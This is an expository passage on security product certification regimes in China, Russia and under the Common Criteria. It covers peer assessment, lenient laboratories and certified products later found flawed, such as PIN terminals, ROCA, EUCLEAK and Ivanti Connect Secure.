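China's present system dates from 2023, when the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued *关于调整网络安全专用产品安全管理有关事项的公告* (2023), which covers security products on an official list. Since July of that year, a company may sell or supply such a product only after an institution designated by the agencies has certified it or found in tests that it meets the mandatory requirements. The rule applies to sales to private customers as well as ministries, whereas a Common Criteria certificate matters mainly for government purchases.

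The list contains 38 kinds of product, according to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. Four are network equipment, and the Cyberspace Administration's *关于调整《网络关键设备和网络安全专用产品目录》的公告* (2023) includes only powerful models of these. For example, a router is covered only if it handles at least 12 terabits per second, and a server only if it has at least eight processors. The other 34 are security products, including firewalls.

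A company that chooses certification submits a sample for laboratory tests, and the certification body keeps checking the product after issuing the certificate. Under the 2023 rules of China's certification regulator, CNCA (*网络关键设备和网络安全专用产品安全认证实施规则*), each model or version normally counts as a separate case. The mandatory standard is GB 42250 for security products and GB 40050 for network equipment, so even a Chinese EAL certificate would not be enough.

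The 2023 reform also dealt with duplicate testing inside China. Security products had needed a sales licence, and separate certification rules applied to government purchases. The agencies abolished both and said they wanted Chinese certification and testing institutions to accept each other's results. A larger version of this problem led to the CCRA, but within China a single government could settle it by order.

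### China's rules for systems and encryption

A certified firewall becomes part of a larger system, and that whole system must also satisfy China's graded protection scheme. The operator grades the system from 1 to 5 by how much harm a failure or attack could cause, and the police supervise the result. A small company's website might be at level 2 and a bank's payment system at level 3 or above. Higher levels require stronger protection and regular assessments.

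The scheme has also affected which products operators may buy. Rules from 2007 required operators of systems at level 3 and above to choose security products that came from Chinese-owned makers and had Chinese intellectual property in their core technology. A foreign maker could not meet the ownership condition by passing a test.

Commercial cryptography, which China defines as encryption for information that is not a state secret, has its own regulator and certificates. Foreign companies used to be unable to get these certificates. In *China's Transitional Review Mechanism* (2009), a submission to the World Trade Organization (WTO), the European Communities complained that only products made in China could be certified. Foreign-owned companies with factories in China couldn't obtain certificates either, and the government and state-owned enterprises could buy only certified products.

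Chinese law has been more open since the Cryptography Law took effect in January 2020. The law promises foreign-owned companies in China equal treatment and makes certification voluntary for most products, though it remains compulsory for listed products that affect national security or the public interest. It also forbids officials to demand source code from makers of commercial encryption or from the institutions that test it, although a laboratory may still need the code for its own work. To get a certificate, a product must also support Chinese algorithms such as SM4, so a module validated under FIPS 140 would usually need changes as well as new tests.

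### Certification by FSTEC and the FSB

Russia divides security certification between two agencies, as CIBIT (2025), a Russian information security firm, described in slides from December 2025. The Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC), a defence agency, handles products such as firewalls and operating systems. The Federal Security Service (FSB), the domestic intelligence service, handles encryption. A firewall that encrypts remote connections may therefore need both agencies' approval. For the digital rouble, CIBIT listed the requirement to use only certified encryption together with the requirement to give authorised bodies access.

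On paper, FSTEC's procedure resembles other certification schemes. Under FSTEC's *Об утверждении Положения о системе сертификации средств защиты информации* (2018), which governs its certification system, the maker chooses an accredited laboratory and applies to FSTEC in Russian. FSTEC decides whether to accept the application and which certification body will handle it. It can refuse if its own database lists a vulnerability in the product or if other authorities have warned it about a threat. The laboratory tests the product, and the certification body issues a certificate for up to five years.

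In 2021 FSTEC added that it would not certify foreign security products whose use Russian law restricts or bans, whatever their test results.

FSTEC at first borrowed heavily from the Common Criteria. During the 2010s it wrote protection profiles for firewalls, antivirus software and operating systems, and its 2018 order still allows certification against a security target. A methodological document from Russia's central bank has a section claiming conformity with GOST R ISO/IEC 15408, the Russian edition of the Common Criteria.

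FSTEC then introduced its own scale of "trust levels". According to Dmitry Shevtsov, a department head at the agency, laboratories began to apply it in June 2019, along with a new method for finding vulnerabilities and undeclared capabilities. The current version is FSTEC's *Требования по безопасности информации, устанавливающие уровни доверия к средствам технической защиты информации* (2020), in force since January 2021. It has six levels, with level 1 the highest. The public extract describes the three lowest, and the rest are presumably for state secrets.

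| | Level 6 | Level 5 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State systems in which it may be used | Class 3, the least sensitive | Class 2 | Class 1 |
| Evidence about the software | A design down to the level of modules | Also the source code, except for third-party parts that don't affect security | Also a mathematically proven model of the rules for access and filtering |
| Evidence about the hardware | A list of the chips that matter for security | Also circuit diagrams, and an entry in the register of Russian electronics | Also the code that describes the hardware |
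| Deadline for telling customers how to limit the risk from a flaw | None | 72 hours | 48 hours |

Laboratories have to search for undeclared capabilities at all three levels. Russia also requires deeper evidence much earlier than the Common Criteria do. FSTEC requires source code at its second-lowest level, while the Common Criteria require it from EAL4. FSTEC requires a mathematical model at Level 4, while the Common Criteria first require one at EAL6. Makers therefore have to hand over more to Russian laboratories, though this doesn't show that those laboratories do better work.

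The hardware rule is harder to justify as a test of security. Since January 2022, a firewall sold as a complete device has needed hardware on the Russian register to reach level 5. From 2028, the processors, memory and network cards in level 4 products will also have to be on the register. A government can defend the rule if it fears hidden functions in foreign chips, but the rule also favours Russian manufacturers, regardless of how foreign devices perform in laboratory tests.

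The public sector provides much of the demand. New protection requirements took effect on 1 March 2026. They cover the information systems of state bodies, state enterprises and public institutions (ibtrans.ru, 2026).

### Western source code in Russian laboratories

For years, several large Western companies allowed source-code inspections so that they could sell in Russia. Reuters' *More Tech Giants Are Bowing to Russian Demands for Security Secrets* (2017) reports, based on FSTEC's records, that the agency reviewed source code for 13 Western products between 1996 and 2013, and carried out 28 reviews in the three years before the article. Most of the increase came after Russia annexed Crimea and relations with the United States collapsed.

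IBM, Cisco, SAP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and McAfee allowed reviews, according to Reuters. They tried to limit the risk by using "clean rooms", secure premises where reviewers could read the code but not copy or change it. SAP used one of its own buildings in Germany, and McAfee used its premises in the United States. Cisco said it checked the code for exploitable weaknesses before letting anyone else see it.

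Companies had commercial reasons to comply. IBM announced that FSTEC had certified its WebSphere MQ software after tests at a Russian laboratory, and expected the certificate to help it sell to state organisations. The market research firm International Data Corporation expected the whole Russian IT market to be worth $18.4 billion in 2017. Companies that refused could wait indefinitely for approval or be turned down.

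In 2016 Symantec stopped using outside laboratories that had ties to a foreign state or earned most of their money from compulsory security tests. One of them was Echelon, a Moscow company that worked for Russia's military and police and had received medals from the Defence Ministry. Echelon's chief executive told Reuters that the company was private and independent and that the medals were insignificant. Symantec lost approval to sell some of its business products and was left with very little business in Russia. It did not claim that Russia had tried to hack its products.

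American officials were worried because the FSB was both a regulator and, according to the US government, a participant in major hacks, including the theft of data from 500 million Yahoo accounts. The FSB denied this. Officials warned companies about the source code reviews but had no legal power to stop them unless a product had restricted military uses or the sale broke sanctions. In 2018 Congress passed a law that requires suppliers to tell the Defense Department if they have let certain foreign governments review the source code of products the department uses.

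None of the officials who spoke to Reuters could name a hack that a review had made possible. This is weak evidence that the reviews were harmless, because victims seldom learn how an attacker found a flaw. A clean room prevents reviewers from copying code, but they can still remember a serious mistake they notice in it.

FSTEC replied that its reviews followed international practice. In May 2008 a Chinese official named Liu had made a similar argument to an American delegation, according to a leaked US cable (WikiLeaks, 2008). China planned to review the source code of products above a certain assurance level, and Liu compared this with the Common Criteria.

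They were partly right, since a laboratory in Germany also reads source code for an EAL4 evaluation. But under the CCRA the vendor decides whether to seek EAL4 and can choose a laboratory in any of 18 countries. A vendor that distrusts one government can have its product certified in another country and still sell to the first. A company selling to the Russian state has no such choice. The 2018 order made its position worse by requiring FSTEC's certification tests to take place in Russia, which seems to rule out what SAP and McAfee had done.

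Both IBM (2022) and Cisco stopped doing business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine, but leaving could not undo the earlier reviews.

### The same standard without recognition

A shared standard has not been enough for China and Russia to recognise Swedish certificates. All three countries have had their own editions of the Common Criteria for more than 20 years, and each has accredited laboratories and a body to supervise them.

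Recognition also requires a government to accept the judgement of foreign officials. China and Russia have not joined the CCRA, even under consumer membership, which would require them to accept American certificates. To issue recognised certificates of its own, China would have to let foreign experts, possibly from the NSA, watch its certification body at work.

Other members would have to agree as well. If the unanimity rule of 2000 still applies, Ukraine, which joined in 2025, could block Russia.

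Chinese exporters get some of the benefits of the CCRA even though China has not joined it and accepts none of its obligations. A Chinese company can hire a laboratory in Spain and obtain a Spanish certificate that Japan recognises, as Huawei has done, though several CCRA members exclude Chinese suppliers from sensitive networks anyway. A Swedish company has no equivalent route into China.

### Trade complaints

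The cost of separate certification falls first on vendors. According to figures from Congress's audit office that a US official cited at the meeting with Liu, such testing costs $80,000 to $350,000 and takes 4 to 24 months. A vendor that sells in several closed markets may have to pay a similar amount in each, and again for later versions.

In January 2008 China announced that security certification would be compulsory for a range of IT products from May 2009, under 13 sets of rules. Its trading partners took the matter to the WTO. The European Communities' *China's Transitional Review Mechanism* (2008) estimated that each assessment would take at least 9 to 12 months, so the newest technology would reach Chinese customers late or not at all. It also warned that companies would be unable to hand over the information China wanted, because their businesses depended on keeping it secret.

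The pressure led a Chinese vice premier to promise a delay in September 2008. The following year, China postponed the rules to May 2010 and limited them to public procurement. The European Communities welcomed this but feared that "public procurement" would include state-owned banks, energy companies and telecoms operators. They also asked China to accept more foreign test results for products in general.

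The concession didn't last, and the 2023 system applies to every sale of a listed product, even though the Europeans had urged China in 2008 not to require security certification for commercial and consumer goods. Complaints at the WTO seem to have delayed and narrowed one set of rules without making China more willing to rely on foreign laboratories.

Other disputes have gone on for years. In February 2021, China's 1999 encryption regulation was still on the agenda of the WTO's committee on technical barriers to trade (WTO, 2021). In June 2023, Japan complained about a Chinese security standard for office devices, with support from the EU and the Philippines (WTO, 2023). That standard was voluntary, but the Europeans had complained in 2009 that China sometimes made such standards compulsory by writing them into certification rules.

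Customers at home are also worse off, because they have fewer products to choose from. Russia normally requires a special notification before anyone can import a device with encryption, including ordinary phones and laptops. In February 2026 the government extended a simplified procedure until the end of the year, according to AK&M's *The Cabinet of Ministers extended the simplified procedure* (2026). It presumably considered the supply of devices more important than the usual paperwork.

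In March 2024 China raised a concern of its own about the EU's draft rules for the EUCC. WTO (2024) lists the concern but does not give China's reasons. Without an agreement between the two, the EUCC does not recognise Chinese certificates and China does not recognise European ones.

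## Whether peer assessment can detect a weak national scheme

CCRA members have to judge foreign certification bodies because, unlike China and Russia, they accept those bodies' certificates. If the Swedish body accepts careless laboratory reports, or passes a product because another part of the Swedish government wants it to, the Japanese ministry receives a certificate that looks like any other. The members' main safeguard is peer assessment by certifiers from other countries.

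### Shadow certification

An applicant must pass a shadow certification by at least two foreign experts before it can issue recognised certificates. The CCRA's *Conducting Shadow Certifications* (2020) gives the detailed rules.

Suppose Jordan, which joined as a consumer in 2024, wants to become an issuer. It applies to the management committee and agrees to pay the costs of the experts who assess it, even if its application fails. Each expert must have worked as a certifier for at least two years. The experts start reading the Jordanian body's manuals about four weeks before a visit of up to two weeks.

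During the visit, the assessors go through the file of an evaluation, including the laboratory's reports, the certifier's comments and the minutes of meetings, to see whether the certifier noticed problems and got them fixed. For example, if the laboratory concluded that a firewall blocks malformed traffic after trying only one kind, the file should contain a question from the certifier and a proper answer from the laboratory.

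The experts then rate the body as compliant, conditionally compliant or non-compliant. If they find faults, Jordan has 30 days to propose remedies and six months to carry them out. The management committee then holds a 75-day ballot, and Jordan joins only if the vote is unanimous.

Peer assessment seriously tests how a certification body supervises its laboratories, but it tests the laboratories themselves much less. Under the CCRA, the experts are not supposed to review a laboratory's work independently, because ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, already covers it. To show that its laboratories are technically competent, the applicant only has to describe how it checks them. A laboratory can refuse to let the experts visit, and the applicant can give them edited versions of documents it is not allowed to share.

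The applicant also influences which work the experts see. The experts, or the executive subcommittee that coordinates their work, choose the evaluation from at least two candidates that the applicant puts forward. A body with one excellent certifier could presumably offer two of that person's cases. This is partly unavoidable, because a newcomer may have few other evaluations to offer.

### What a sample of two can reveal

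Once Jordan was issuing certificates, it would be due for a voluntary assessment at least every five years. Each assessment would cover at least two products, and Jordan would again have six months to fix any faults.

Two products are a small sample, even with full cooperation. If a share *f* of a scheme's evaluations is poor and the assessors pick two at random, the chance that both are sound is (1 − *f*)², so the chance that at least one is poor is 1 − (1 − *f*)². If one evaluation in ten is poor, the assessors have a 19% chance of finding at least one.

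| Share of poor evaluations | Chance of finding one in a sample of two | Chance over three assessments (six evaluations) | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 26% | 59 |
| 10% | 19% | 47% | 29 |
| 30% | 51% | 88% | 9 |
| 50% | 75% | 98% | 5 |

A scheme that gets three in ten evaluations wrong has about an even chance of passing its first periodic assessment without the assessors seeing a faulty evaluation. Three assessments would probably expose the scheme, but they could take 15 years.

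These figures rest on the generous assumptions that the choice is random and that the assessors always recognise a poor evaluation. If the assessors notice only half of the poor evaluations they examine, the 51% in the table falls to 28%. If the assessed body can steer them towards its best work, the chance of detecting a poor evaluation could be close to zero.

The calculation also shows why a bad result is more informative to other members than a good one. Suppose the Japanese certification body thinks there is a 20% chance that a foreign scheme is weak, meaning that 30% of its evaluations are poor, and that otherwise only 2% are. If the assessors find nothing wrong, the chance that the scheme is weak drops to 11%. If they find a poor evaluation, it rises to 76%. Members should therefore take a single bad finding seriously, even if the assessed body calls it an isolated slip.

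Besides sampling case files, assessors look at how the body trains its staff, assigns cases and keeps its laboratories consistent. Two files are enough to reveal a weakness that affects every case, such as certifiers never questioning a laboratory's report. Peer assessment is therefore fairly good at finding a body that is understaffed or doesn't know its job, but much worse at finding a mostly competent body that certifies some products too easily.

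Deliberate dishonesty is even harder to detect. If an intelligence service told certifiers to ignore a back door in a domestic product, the certifiers could produce a file of sensible questions and answers that didn't mention it. Applicants sign a declaration about unfair advantages, but a government willing to hide a back door would presumably sign that too.

### What the files leave out

Assessors depend on the laboratory's records, which can be weak evidence even when the evaluator was honest. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, gives an example from his time as an evaluator at an American laboratory. The evaluator types a wrong password over an encrypted connection to check that the product refuses it. The recorded traffic shows an encrypted exchange and then a closed connection, but not why the connection closed, so the evidence depends partly on the evaluator's notes.

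A certifier or foreign assessor who reads the file later has to trust the evaluator's notes on a test, even though an evaluator who had skipped it could write much the same thing. The assessors could check by repeating the test, but they are not supposed to redo the laboratory's work under the CCRA's procedure for new applicants.

Outside researchers see even less. Patel notes that the security target and certification report are public, but the laboratory's full technical report is not. Researchers can buy the product and attack it, but they usually can't tell whether the laboratory tried the same attack.

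### Choosing an easy laboratory

The vendor chooses the laboratory and pays for the evaluation. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson argue in *Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices* (2009) that the vendor will naturally pick the laboratory that charges least and gives its product the least trouble. They trace the problem to the end of the Orange Book approach.

Suppose two laboratories in different CCRA countries offer to evaluate the Swedish company's firewall. The first needs six months and is known for asking awkward questions about source code. The second offers to finish in four months for two thirds of the price, and it seldom finds any problems. Japan will accept either certificate equally, so the company has little reason to choose the stricter laboratory unless it wants help finding its own mistakes. If enough vendors choose the more lenient laboratory, the stricter one has to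 relax its standards or lose the business.

Recognition makes this worse, because the company can choose a laboratory in any of 18 countries and still sell to all 36 members. It also weakens a government's reasons to be strict, because the fees stay in the country while many of the buyers who rely on a weak certificate live elsewhere. Laboratories also employ skilled people and bring in foreign customers, and Drimer and colleagues suspect that agencies are reluctant to drive this work abroad.

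National certification bodies are supposed to prevent this by licensing the laboratories and checking each report. According to Drimer and colleagues, however, these bodies appeared never to have revoked a laboratory's licence, for fear of undermining confidence in the system. The absence of revocations could also mean that laboratories rarely deserved to lose their licences. Laboratories have some reason to be careful, since a licence is valuable and a public failure would embarrass them.

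The assessors have mixed incentives. They come from certification bodies whose laboratories compete with the host country's, which might make them strict. But the country they criticise may send the experts who assess their own scheme next, which might make them lenient. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the people involved.

### The payment terminals

The researchers' main case is the terminal where shoppers insert a bank card and type a PIN. In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) examined two of the most widely used models in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, which they bought online for less than $20 each.

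British banks had chosen cheap cards that could not handle an encrypted PIN, so the terminal sent the PIN to the card's chip unencrypted. The chip also sent the terminal a copy of the data on the card's magnetic stripe. Anyone who tapped the connection between them could copy the stripe and use the PIN to withdraw cash in a country whose machines didn't read chips.

Both terminals had sensors meant to detect tampering. But the Ingenico had an unprotected compartment at the back, with holes in the circuit board behind it, so the researchers could reach the line with a bent paperclip. On the Dione they drilled a hole 0.8 millimetres wide and pushed in a needle. They also tapped a terminal in a London shop for a BBC programme and read a journalist's card details and PIN without setting off the alarm.

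Both models had passed an evaluation for Visa. To pass, a terminal had to meet one of several conditions, such as that planting a device to steal PINs would take more than ten hours or cost more than $25,000. The Ingenico had also passed a Common Criteria evaluation for APACS, the British banks' trade association, against a profile that required it to resist such devices. The researchers concluded that neither terminal met the requirements.

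Drimer and colleagues wrote to Visa, APACS, the manufacturers and GCHQ in November 2007. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, was then responsible for the country's certification body. They asked for the evaluation reports and asked whether the laboratories would lose their licences. They report that the replies came only when the BBC was about to broadcast its programme in February 2008, and that Ingenico and Visa never answered.

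- VeriFone, which had taken over Dione, referred them to APACS, Visa and GCHQ.
- APACS denied that the evaluations were defective. It said the attack was harder than the researchers claimed and that criminals had simpler methods, so it would not withdraw the terminals. It refused to name the laboratories or publish their reports.
- GCHQ replied that reports on certified products had to be public under the recognition arrangement, but that the Ingenico had only been "evaluated" under the Common Criteria, not certified. No national certification body had supervised the work.

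GCHQ also argued that a certification body's direct involvement in each evaluation counters any race to the bottom between laboratories. The researchers thought their results were inconsistent with this confidence, but no certification body had checked the Ingenico evaluation, so its failure isn't evidence of how well such checks work. If anything, it fits GCHQ's claim that laboratories need supervision. The case is also only partial evidence that the vendor's money caused the failure, since the researchers doubted that anyone could build a cheap, compact terminal that met the requirements.

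The case does show a gap that peer assessment could not have closed. A certification body had licensed the laboratory, but APACS would not say in which country. Foreign assessors who visited that body would have looked at its certified products, and the Ingenico was not among them. The laboratory could therefore use the Common Criteria name for work that nobody supervised. GCHQ said it would object only if somebody falsely called a product "certified".

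Few buyers would notice the difference between "evaluated" and "certified". The Common Criteria's own website listed certified products under the title "List of Evaluated Products" until after the researchers first published their work. In 2026, Patel, a former evaluator, still described the terminal as certified.

### What the members publish

The expert team's report on an applicant goes to the CCRA's executive subcommittee, then to the management committee. The procedure has no step for publishing the report, and the applicant arranges any non-disclosure agreements with the experts. The public learns that an applicant has succeeded when the members add the new body to their list.

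Between September 2012 and December 2025, the CCRA announced on its news page that India, Singapore, Poland and Qatar had become issuers. The page listed no refusals, failed assessments or suspensions. Perhaps no body failed in those 13 years, or perhaps applicants in difficulty withdrew or fixed their faults before a vote. The announcements don't show which of these happened, which issuers agreed to periodic assessments, or what the assessors found.

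A body that expected to fail could also stop issuing certificates and give another reason. There is no sign that anyone has done this. Britain's NCSC cited weak demand when it stopped in 2019, and it had no obvious reason to invent that. But before Singapore left in 2015, representatives of three CCRA committees tried to find another solution with its officials, so members evidently deal with some problems in private before the public hears of them.

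Confidentiality is useful because a certification body may be more open with assessors who won't publish its mistakes, and because it protects the vendors' secrets in the files. The members could still publish the date and overall verdict of each assessment without revealing those mistakes or secrets. The Japanese ministry would then at least know whether anyone had examined the Swedish body in the last five years.

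### Compulsory assessment

Under the EUCC, by contrast, a body that certifies at the level "high" can't refuse peer assessment. For smart cards and similar hardware, interviewing evaluators should also make assessors more likely to recognise a poor evaluation, though the samples are still small.

The EUCC has also added another layer of supervision. According to FMV, private bodies now issue the certificates in the EU, so the CCRA has agreed on a procedure for them to use its mark, despite its 2006 decision against commercial certifiers. The procedure involves licensing the private bodies and overseeing each certificate.

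Having an official oversee every certificate avoids the sampling problem, as long as the official does more than skim each file. But the official works for the home government, which may want its laboratories to do well. A foreign assessor now has to judge how well the Swedish state supervises a private certifier that supervises a commercial laboratory.

Accreditation bodies, which check the competence of laboratories and certifiers in many fields, also examine one another. In the EU, Regulation 765/2008 requires every national accreditation body to undergo regular peer evaluation, and requires European Accreditation, the association that organises the evaluations, to publish the outcome. These rules are considerably stricter than the CCRA's on consent and publicity.

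It matters for the CCRA as well, since the CCRA's experts leave the laboratory's own work to the accreditation system. But an accreditation body may accredit laboratories that test blood, concrete and firewalls, and the foreign evaluators who visit it can't be specialists in all of them. They mainly judge whether it runs competent assessments. Foreign experts therefore examine both the accreditor and the certification body, but neither system requires them to retest a product the laboratory has evaluated.

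CCRA members could get more direct evidence from proficiency tests, which are common for laboratories in other fields. An organiser sends the same sample to several laboratories and compares their results with an answer it already knows. For security evaluations, the members could hide a few flaws in a firewall and have laboratories in different countries examine it, ideally without being told it was a test. SOG-IS can similarly choose products for a body to analyse when that body applies to certify specialised hardware.

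Patel reports that evaluations routinely take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a full evaluation of a firewall that is meant to fail would cost several million across all 18 issuing countries. The members would have to pay the laboratories themselves, since no vendor has a reason to do so. They could reduce the cost by testing one function, such as the administrator's login, instead of a whole product.

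## What flaws in certified products show about certificates

Even if the Swedish certification body does its job well, the Japanese ministry needs to know how much it can learn from a certificate. It can get some idea from certified products that later turned out to have serious flaws. These include chips that evaluators had tested against very capable attackers, and network products that only had to pass the tests in a protection profile.

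### Matching certificates to known vulnerabilities

In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) tried to find the publicly known flaws in every product with a Common Criteria certificate. They collected 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates from the official portal, and their software compared the certificates with the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public catalogue of security flaws.

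The database lists the vendor, name and version of each affected product. The software accepted a match if the vendor was the same, the version numbers agreed and the product's name was close enough to the title on the certificate. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and judged 89% of the matches correct.

The study found known vulnerabilities for 88 active and 274 archived certificates, about 7% of the total. Products in the other 93% may also have flaws, because the software could match only 684 certificates to any product in the database. More than half of those 684 had a vulnerability, but that share is probably too high for certified products in general, since a product often enters the database only after someone reports a flaw in it.

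About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the certification date. The rest were already public, though the vendor may have fixed some of them in the version the laboratory examined. The most common programming mistakes were much the same as in open-source software.

Janovsky and colleagues also tested whether products with deeper evaluations had fewer or milder vulnerabilities while their certificates were valid. They left out smart cards, whose makers seldom report flaws to the database. The table gives some of their rank correlations, where zero means no relationship and −1 means that a higher level always went with fewer or milder vulnerabilities.

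| Requirement | Number of vulnerabilities | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| EAL | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.33 |
| Control of product versions | −0.08 | −0.35 |

A product's EAL therefore gives a buyer almost no indication of how many vulnerabilities researchers will find in it. Products with higher levels do tend to have less severe vulnerabilities, but the correlation is only −0.28, which leaves most of the variation in severity unexplained.

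These figures also don't prove that deeper evaluation made the products safer. A data diode with an EAL7 certificate does one simple thing, while a firewall with an EAL2 certificate may have hundreds of functions, so the diode would probably have milder flaws even without evaluation. Companies that pay for deep evaluations may also be more careful developers to begin with. And the stronger correlations leave out every product without known flaws, because such a product has no average severity.

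The software also counted flaws in parts of a product that the vendor had excluded from the evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues give the example of a network camera with a Norwegian certificate, whose evaluation assumed that no attacker could connect a device to its local network. If a flaw let someone attack the camera over that network, the study would count it against the certificate, although the evaluators had probably never tested for it. The researchers defended this choice because users generally expect a certificate to cover the whole product.

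### What the evaluators know and the buyer doesn't

Vulnerability counts don't explain how an evaluation missed something. Patel, the former evaluator, sorted the ways evaluations go wrong into nine classes. He used public documents and his own experience at one American laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and he makes no claim about how common each failure is.

| Part of the evaluation | Typical failure |
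|---|---|
| Scope | The vendor leaves out parts that customers rely on, or includes parts it can't document |
| Conformance to a profile | The product lacks a feature that the profile requires |
| Claimed functions | The security target lists twelve encryption options, but the product offers nine |
| Evidence | The records don't show why a test had the right result |
| Cryptography | The algorithm's certificate is for a different key size or processor |
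| Test coverage | The laboratory tests most thoroughly where testing is easiest |
| Vulnerability analysis | Buyers imagine a determined attack, but the laboratory mainly checks for known flaws |
| User guidance | The instructions don't produce the evaluated configuration, or a restart undoes it |
| After certification | The vendor changes the software, or administrators change the settings |

Many of these failures only delay the certificate. If three encryption options are missing, for example, the laboratory normally notices and the vendor has to correct the security target. Gaps in test coverage are worse for a foreign buyer because they can remain after the product has passed.

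Suppose the Swedish firewall accepts encrypted connections from administrators and also opens its own encrypted connections to a log server. The evaluator can easily test the incoming connections with tools on a laptop. To test the outgoing ones, the evaluator has to make the firewall start them in particular ways, which its menus may not allow. According to Patel, evaluators test such functions less thoroughly, and the certificate doesn't show this. Evaluators also test requirements one at a time, so they can miss a flaw that appears only when two functions work together.

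The laboratory in Sweden therefore knows which of its results are weak, while the ministry in Japan sees only that the firewall passed. Publishing more is part of the remedy. Janovsky and colleagues recommend clearer descriptions of what the evaluation covered and tests that others can repeat.

Vulnerability analysis is harder to improve in this way. Patel, who had less experience with it than with the other classes, points out that a standard can require an evaluator to search, form hypotheses and test them, but can't require them to find an unknown flaw. How deeply the evaluator looks depends on skill, curiosity and the time left. This limit also affects the most demanding evaluations.

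### ROCA

In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in a software library from the German chip maker Infineon. The library generated RSA key pairs, and the flaw made it possible to work out the private key from the public one, which nobody should be able to do. Some of the affected chips had passed evaluations against attackers with High potential.

Estonia's identity cards used one of the affected chips, under a French certificate. On 20 June 2017 an Austrian health-service provider reported the problem to all EU members in a memo that named two other card products, both with German certificates. The Estonian government didn't learn that its cards were affected until early September, shortly before local elections in which people could use the cards to vote online.

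Certificates often refer to the certificates of a product's components, so an official could have tried to trace the flaw from the memo. Janovsky and colleagues did this afterwards. From the two German card certificates they identified two chips, and through those chips they found more than a hundred other certificates, but not Estonia's. The Estonian card had a different chip with the same library, so to find it an official would have had to work out that the cards shared the library rather than the chip.

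The public database's entry for ROCA at first mentioned only trusted platform modules, mostly in laptops, and left out Infineon's smart cards. The sec-certs software later linked ROCA directly to 16 certificates and found another 119 that referred to those 16, although a reference doesn't always mean that one product contains the other.

### EUCLEAK

*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) described another flaw in Infineon's cryptographic library, in the way it made digital signatures. How long one step took depended on a secret number, so somebody with the device and expensive equipment could measure its electromagnetic emissions for a few minutes and later calculate its secret key.

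Roche, of the French security company NinjaLab, demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey, a small device used to log in to websites. An attacker with the secret key could make a working copy of the device. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) reports that NCC Group, another security company, later reproduced the flaw at a client's request.

The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, while the chips and the affected part of the library went through about 80 evaluations at AVA_VAN.4 or 5, the two highest levels of vulnerability analysis. If each evaluation had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, there was a 98% chance that at least one would find it. Even at 1% each, there was a 55% chance. Either the chance was tiny every time or the evaluations were not independent, and probably both were true.

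The evaluations had a lot in common. They covered the same library, and those of finished cards could rely on the earlier evaluation of the chip. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the laboratory that first evaluated a product usually re-evaluates it too, because the laboratory's earlier methods and results are confidential. The SOG-IS members' shared catalogue of attacks may also have led evaluators to miss the same weaknesses.

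As far as Roche knew, this attack was also the first to show that this standard way of doing the calculation could leak secrets through such measurements. Infineon had disguised the secret number during the calculation, which may have reassured evaluators who checked the code. They should have had access to the source code at these levels, while Roche had to work out how the library behaved by studying a similar card he could program. More documents would probably not have helped the evaluators much, because they apparently didn't suspect this step.

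BSI, the German certification body, treated the flaw as serious enough to require new certificates. It recertified three Infineon trusted platform modules with updated software, according to heise online's late-2024 report *EUCLEAK*. BSI was still analysing other products with Infineon chips at the time. It had given notice through the SOG-IS disclosure process and left manufacturers to tell their customers about updates.

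BSI also investigated German identity cards, passports and residence permits, some of which use Infineon chips. According to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*, BSI concluded that the attack would not work on them because they don't combine those chips with Infineon's library. Yubico, the manufacturer of YubiKeys, had replaced the library in newer models, but older ones can't receive new software and so remained vulnerable. Yubico called the risk low and, according to early reports from customers, refused to exchange the older keys.

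Most users had little to fear, since an attacker would need the device, costly equipment and considerable skill. Roche thought people were still safer with an affected YubiKey than without one. A state that recognises a certificate at AVA_VAN.5 can reasonably assume that skilled evaluators tried the attacks they knew about, which is far more than it can assume from an EAL2 certificate. But it shouldn't treat 80 such evaluations as independent confirmations.

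### Ivanti Connect Secure

In February 2024, NIAP certified two Ivanti products while attackers were exploiting flaws in them that were already public. Ivanti Connect Secure provides a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel through which employees can connect to their organisation's network from elsewhere. Ivanti Policy Secure controls which users and devices may enter a network.

The dates come from the DoD Office of Inspector General's *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025). CISA is the US agency responsible for the cybersecurity of civilian government.

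| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5–6 October 2023 | The laboratory searches public sources for known flaws in the two products |
| 15 December 2023 | The laboratory finishes its evaluation reports |
| 10 January 2024 | Ivanti discloses two flaws, one of them critical |
| 19 January | CISA issues an emergency directive to civilian agencies |
| 29 January | The NSA issues its own directive for national security systems |
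| 31 January–8 February | Ivanti discloses three more flaws |
| 6 February | The laboratory searches again and partly retests the products with Ivanti's patches |
| 8 and 14 February | Ivanti releases replacement patches, because attackers are still getting in |
| 23 February | NIAP certifies both products |
| 14 May | The Inspector General's office tells NIAP about the problem |
| 30 July 2025 | Both products are still on NIAP's list |

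NIAP officials said they had relied on the laboratory's report that Ivanti had patched the flaws. They didn't know about the fifth flaw, which Ivanti disclosed two days after the laboratory's second search, or about the replacement patches. NIAP's policy was not to certify products with known vulnerabilities, but its procedures didn't require anyone to search again just before certification.

The NSA runs NIAP, and NIAP's staff had access to the portal where the NSA distributes its directives, but they weren't required to check for directives against a product. The published version of the advisory hides most of what the NSA's directive said, but it implies that agencies had to disconnect the products from national security systems.

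The laboratory had never tested the VPN, the main reason for buying Connect Secure. Ivanti had chosen to have the product evaluated against the profile for network devices, and NIAP allowed this. The choice was unusual, since more than 97% of the VPN products on NIAP's list had been evaluated against a VPN profile. Buyers could have found the omission in the evaluation documents, but not on the list.

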